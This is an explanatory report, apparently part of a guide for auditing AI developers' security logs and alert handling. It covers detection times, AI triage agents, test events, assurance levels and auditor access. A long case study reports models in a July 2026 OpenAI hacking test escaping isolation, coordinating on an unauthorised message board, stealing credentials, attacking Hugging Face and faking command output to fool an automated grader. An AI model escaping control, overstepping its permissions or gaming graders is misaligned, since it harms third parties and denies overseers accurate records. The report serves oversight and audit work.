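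Attackers often go unnoticed for a long time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in intrusions the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to detect the attacker was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, longer than an audit quarter. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites a longer figure of 241 days from IBM, which includes the time to contain the breach. Mandiant's figures come from intrusions that needed investigating, so they probably underrepresent attacks that an analyst stopped in the first hour.

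These figures affect how far back an investigation should look. If an analyst searches one week of logs, finds nothing and closes the case, an intruder who arrived three months earlier could still be there. Kutscher describes malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. By then, a company that keeps logs for 90 days has no record of the original break-in.

Severity labels can also be misleading. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as high priority. The 18 alerts labelled minor in the example may therefore deserve more attention. No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, which is a strong argument for automatic containment.

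### Letting software triage alerts

Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate. Automating it can save a lot of work, and software doesn't get tired. Ndichu and colleagues report that DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a group at once, reduced analysts' workload by about 90 percent in its published evaluation. Another system recognised 99.6 percent of the most critical alerts at one organisation.

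Evidence from real security centres is limited, however. Few of the survey's 87 core studies tested a system in live operation, and studies of filters in production seldom report defences against attackers who design their activity to look harmless. Some systems learn by imitating analysts' past decisions, so they could also learn the analysts' bad habits.

AI agents based on language models can search the logs before deciding, as an analyst would. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The best agent wrongly dismissed 91 of the attack alerts (40.4 percent), and the worst dismissed 70.2 percent.

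The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing had happened, though it may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. One agent dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. Asking agents to review their own work made their decisions less accurate. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

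Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and commits to a proposed decision, the second runs the searches, and the third challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. The fourth decides, and can ask for more evidence. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert was harmless or its search was sufficiently complete. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent, and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to human analysts. The agents it was compared with sent 8.5 to 14.0 percent.

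AIDA's results are encouraging but narrow. All the alerts came from one scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of website scanning. Only two involved an intruder gaining extra privileges, which is closer to how someone would steal weights. The main tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and newer models may do better. But a much smaller model performed almost as well within AIDA, which suggests that how a company organises the work matters a lot. AIDA also keeps a record of evidence, proposals and challenges that agents can add to but not overwrite, which is close to what an auditor wants from a human team.

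An AI company may use its own model to triage alerts. Since the EU Code treats AI models as possible insiders, that model could judge alerts about itself. The auditor should ask which model closes alerts, who can change its instructions, and whether a person or a different system reviews alerts about that model.

When real alerts are rare, sampling the alerts that software has closed reveals little about how often it misses attacks. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a random sample of 299 closed alerts has at most about a 3 percent chance of containing a real one. The software could have closed all 299 correctly even if it dismissed every real alert. To measure how often it misses attacks, the auditor has to supply test attacks.

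### When the log holds no events

Planted test events also help the auditor check a log that shows no out-of-range events. She might read a decoy file stored beside the weights, send random data towards the boundary or connect an unregistered device. She first gives a sealed list of the tests and their times to one or two senior people, who can stop staff from shutting down a training run or calling the police in response to a test. She varies the severity of the tests and runs some at night and on weekends. Then she follows each one through the same eight stages as a real event.

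The sample-size formula applies here too. If staff answer all 59 randomly timed tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such events. With 12 successful tests, she can rule out only a failure rate above 22 percent at the same confidence. Even 59 successes give her little evidence about how staff would respond to a kind of attack she didn't imitate.

Staff may learn to recognise the tests. If every decoy has "test" in its name, an analyst can answer the decoy alarms promptly and ignore the rest. Worse, analysts may start to dismiss real alarms because they assume the auditor caused them. They should treat every alarm as real until someone on the sealed list confirms that it is a test.

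Unannounced drills test more of the response than a single alert can. The auditor might tell the night shift that someone is copying the weights, then time how long they take to find a person with authority to cut the connection. For physical alarms, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires tests every six months. A tester takes four steps at one step a second, pauses, and repeats this around the room from different directions. The motion sensors must raise an alarm in at least three of every four consecutive trials.

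A log can also show fewer alarms because somebody loosened the limits. The auditor needs the history of every limit and suppression rule, with the reason for each change and the person who approved it. She can then apply the old limits to the new readings. In another invented example, a company's alarm for outgoing customer traffic went off 14 times in July. On August 1 someone raised the limit from 580 to 900 gigabytes a day, and the alarm didn't go off in August or September. Under the old limit it would have gone off 31 times. The company may have gained customers, in which case its billing records should show similar growth. If they don't, she has found 31 events that nobody investigated.

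Disabled sensors need the same check. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires the monitoring station to display every masked sensor for as long as it stays masked, and the system to record every maintenance period. CDC has a similar rule for vaccine refrigerators. If a temperature alarm goes off repeatedly, staff may not disconnect it until they have found and dealt with the cause.

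## How much an auditor can vouch for, and with what access

After the tests, the auditor has to decide how strongly to word her conclusion. That depends on what she found, how much the company let her see, and how much she had to take on trust.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other fields mostly give one of two kinds of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state an opinion outright, for example that a company's alarm controls operated effectively from July to September. For limited assurance, she does less, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest a serious error. Even reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because she relies on samples and judgement.

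Both conclusions sound reassuring, so readers can easily overestimate the weaker one. An auditor who examined very little could truthfully write that nothing came to her attention. An auditor's report should therefore list what she did and which records she didn't examine.

Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, an auditor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for the part she couldn't check. If the missing evidence could affect everything else, she declines to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for settling disagreements. For example, if a company refused to produce its August storage logs in an audit covering July to September, the auditor could vouch for July and September at most, and should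 report the refusal.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels. These audits cover the whole company, including how its models behave, so the table lists the parts that matter most for logs and security.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access and evidence from logs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of the model through its software interface, written statements from the company, few if any logs | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
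| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of compute allocation, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence, failures of basic security controls | Problems in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, compute accounting, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
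| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, chip attestation, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". The levels differ most in what the auditor assumes. At level 1 she takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but assumes that her samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her. At level 3 she may examine any system or decision, but still has to assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended. At level 4 she drops that assumption too. Several independent teams would attack the verification equipment to see whether it can be fooled,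 and would take some hardware apart to look for tampering.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4, the top two, not yet feasible. They guessed that level 2 would be ready by mid-2026, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027. The last two dates depended on significant investment starting soon, and they called for early pilots of both levels.

An auditor can already run some higher-level tests during a level 2 audit, such as saving tree heads or attaching her own counter to the outgoing fibre. Each test strengthens only the finding it supports, though. A saved tree head, for instance, doesn't help her detect a server missing from the inventory.

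An auditor's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. Suppose an auditor vouches for a company's monitoring up to September 30, and the company moves its model weights to a new cloud provider on October 3. Her conclusion about the earlier period still holds, but customers shouldn't rely on it for monitoring at the new provider.

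### Two conclusions from the same logs

The hypothetical company with 1,240 out-of-range events between July and September claimed that staff had acknowledged 98 percent of alerts on time. It also claimed that every event led to a recorded response. A level 1 auditor might write:

> We read the company's alert policy and its list of 1,059 cases, and interviewed the head of security operations. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the 98 percent figure is seriously wrong. We relied on the list as the company provided it and did not look for events missing from it.

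A level 2 auditor who had gone back to the raw readings might write:

> We applied the company's limits to its raw readings. After excluding 171 approved backups, we found 1,069 events that needed a response. For 12 of them, including two unexplained reads of the model weights, we found no evidence that anyone responded at the time. The claim that every event led to a recorded response is false. We assumed that the raw readings were genuine and that the inventory listed every machine with access to the weights.

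The first conclusion is accurate, but a customer who read only it would probably think the company was safe. The 12 events are the nine suppressed reads of the weight file, the deleted case about outgoing data, and the two responses that somebody wrote up in October with no sign that they took place. None of them would stand out in a list of closed cases.

A level 3 auditor would test the two assumptions at the end of the second conclusion. If she found an unlisted server, the number of unanswered events could be much higher than 12.

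### The risk of giving an auditor access

Logs are useful to thieves as well as auditors. Storage logs show which servers hold the weights and which accounts can read them. Badge records show when the building is emptiest and which employees work alone at night. A list of suppressed alerts may be the most dangerous, because it shows which activity will go unnoticed. At the hypothetical company, a thief who saw the list would know to use the backup account.

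*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of giving outsiders various kinds of access. It was published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper deals with people who test models, so it has no category for logs, but two of its ratings are relevant. It rates access to computing infrastructure as high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended. It rates access to evaluation results, which can reveal known weaknesses, as high risk for accidental exposure. An auditor's working papers would have the same problem. The ratings rest partly on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

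Giving outsiders access has led to leaks and theft. Meta's language model leaked in 2023 after the company released it to approved outside researchers. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, then used the tokens to take large volumes of data. An auditor's account that can read every log store would also be an attractive target.

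Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and a log of each session. The auditor can test the session log with her own queries, because every query she runs should appear in it.

The company can also limit what leaves its control. Each way of doing this makes some kinds of deception easier.

| Arrangement | How it protects the company | How it could mislead the auditor | What she can do |
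|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on site, on the company's computers | No copies leave the building | The company controls the computer and can see what she opens | Choose entries on the day and check them against saved tree heads |
| Redacted extracts | Names and technical details stay hidden | The redactions may cover the entries that matter | Inspect a random sample of the originals on site |
| Queries that staff run while she watches | She needs no account | The screen may show an edited copy, and staff learn what she is testing | Choose the queries on the spot, and look for an event she planted |
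| Secure enclave | Her program reads the whole log, but only agreed results come out | The company may supply an incomplete log | Have the program check the log against the inventory and saved tree heads |

If the company blacks out every name in an extract, the auditor can't check that two different people approved each access to the weights. To allow that check, the company can replace each person's name with a code that stays the same throughout. Each person needs a single code across all their accounts, or someone who approved a request from two accounts would look like two people. The auditor can also ask to see the originals behind a random sample of the redactions, choosing the sample size as she did for alert cases.

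A secure enclave (distinct from a weight enclave) is a protected part of a processor. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read its contents. Attestation lets both sides confirm which program is running. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested such an arrangement on NVIDIA H100 chips with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production. The physical attacks discussed earlier remain a concern.

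For now, auditors should probably read the most sensitive entries on site and use observed queries for the rest. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" studies confidential records and stays out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. They also mention splitting the work so that no auditor sees everything. This limits the damage a careless or corrupt auditor can do, but auditors may miss connections between records. If one person checks the badge log and another checks the cooling firm's visits, both may fail to notice that an engineer's missing entry could fall within a 47-minute gap. The lead auditor therefore needs to see both sets of records.

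### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

An investigation published in August 2026 gave outsiders a much closer look at one developer's internal records than they would get from the model tests and security certificates that Gomez and colleagues described in 2025. It wasn't a security audit, but the investigators faced most of the problems that an auditor of logs would.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an outside investigation. *OpenAI, independent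 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises both.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents had done and why. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

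The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The work doesn't exactly match any of the four levels, because a level 1 auditor would seldom see such detailed internal records, but a level 2 audit takes months and covers the company's security practices.

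### Finding the missing transcripts

OpenAI supplied two main sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in shared software without permission. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether the set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

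OpenAI then searched for every transcript from the hacking tests that mentioned the board in the relevant week, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely writer for another six. METR concluded that the agents in the larger set produced "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one untraced message in 100, up to 4.7 percent of all messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95 percent confidence. Many transcripts also had pieces missing, so METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

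The test worked because the investigators started from the board, which was separate from the transcripts they were checking. The board was harder to check. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. METR found no successful deletions in its transcripts and thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but could not rule that out. Automatic hourly copies to separate storage would have given the investigators something to compare the board with.

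### Wrong times and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators worked these out from moments when the time appeared in something an agent saw, such as a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstated the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and an estimate is most accurate when another known time is close by. As a further check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates agreed with these to within a few minutes.

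Integrity was a more serious problem, because at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries. The agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they had found a way to fake the output of commands. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones could have escaped notice. The investigators' first search for deception had missed the false entries entirely.

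OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of false results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if the graders use a different log. OpenAI may also have meant that no agent edited a stored file. In that case, the log accurately recorded a false result, which no hash chain could have revealed. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the discrepancy. An auditor would need to ask OpenAI which log it meant and compare that log with the 96 transcripts.

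The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and in one case it played down an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific sign that it had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie. An auditor in this position should have a model from a different developer repeat at least part of the work, if the company's confidentiality rules allow it.

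Despite these limits, the records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. These findings are fairly secure because they don't depend on precise times or on every transcript being complete. The conclusion that no agent seriously tried to deceive the humans in charge is much less certain, because a few missed examples would change it.

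### How OpenAI responded to the alerts

METR didn't examine OpenAI's response, so the evidence for it comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

| Alert | What happened next |
|---|---|
| June 27: a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5: an alert followed the failure of a shared system | Staff found that agents had taken control of the system, took it offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
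| July 19, 12:03 UTC: a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

The last response took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first recorded step to stop the tests. At 14:43, while the tests were still running, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. Acknowledging the alert promptly would not have prevented this.

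An auditor who checked only that each alert had a response would have passed all three. The investigation stage was weaker. Staff knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of its existence and significance when they dealt with the July 5 alert. By July 8 the agents had a new board and had reached the internet again. Someone who read the two cases together might have asked whether the agents would rebuild what they had lost. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

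The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. This match is some of the best evidence in the case because the two companies found those two credentials separately.

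OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike worked in support of OpenAI's lawyers. An auditor would want to read its full conclusions and know which findings it had checked.

OpenAI has since set itself time limits that an auditor could test. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the on-call teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could check this by running the monitoring system on the July transcripts, including the ones with false entries, and seeing when the first alert came.

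### Independence and who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it was unusually open about the problem. Still, even an unpaid auditor is not fully independent if she needs the company's permission to return.

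Commercial auditors have the same problem, and their fees create another. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They prefer that the audited company not pay the auditor directly, and they require this at level 3. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from all large developers and assign an auditor to each.

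Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, and that people who move between developers and audit firms observe a waiting period. Some rules from other industries would be hard to apply to AI auditing. Auditors elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only five AI developers and charged them equally would get 20 percent from each. There are also few experts, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions under someone else's lead.

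METR has since asked for stronger terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the OpenAI case, the investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

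### What internal auditors can add

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report to its board. In principle they have unrestricted access all year, so the company can have its most sensitive logs examined without showing them to outsiders. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, a fully outsourced one and a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets but raises more doubts about independence. With the mixture, the company can restrict the most sensitive records to its own staff and show the specialists the rest.

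Checking logs and access controls is also one of the easier jobs to give such a team. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT audit skills transfer well to it, whereas testing a model's dangerous capabilities requires specialists, who are scarce. The results stay valid longer because logging systems change more slowly than models.

Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. It works better as a source of evidence for the outside auditor. An internal team can save detailed logs that the company would otherwise delete after 90 days, test tamper switches every month and record each change to the logging settings. The outside auditor can then repeat a sample of those tests, but she should choose the sample herself.

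She should also ask for the internal team's worst findings and find out what the board did about them. If the team warned in April that one analyst could not cover the night shift, and the shift still had only one analyst in September, the late responses that summer were not just one employee's fault.
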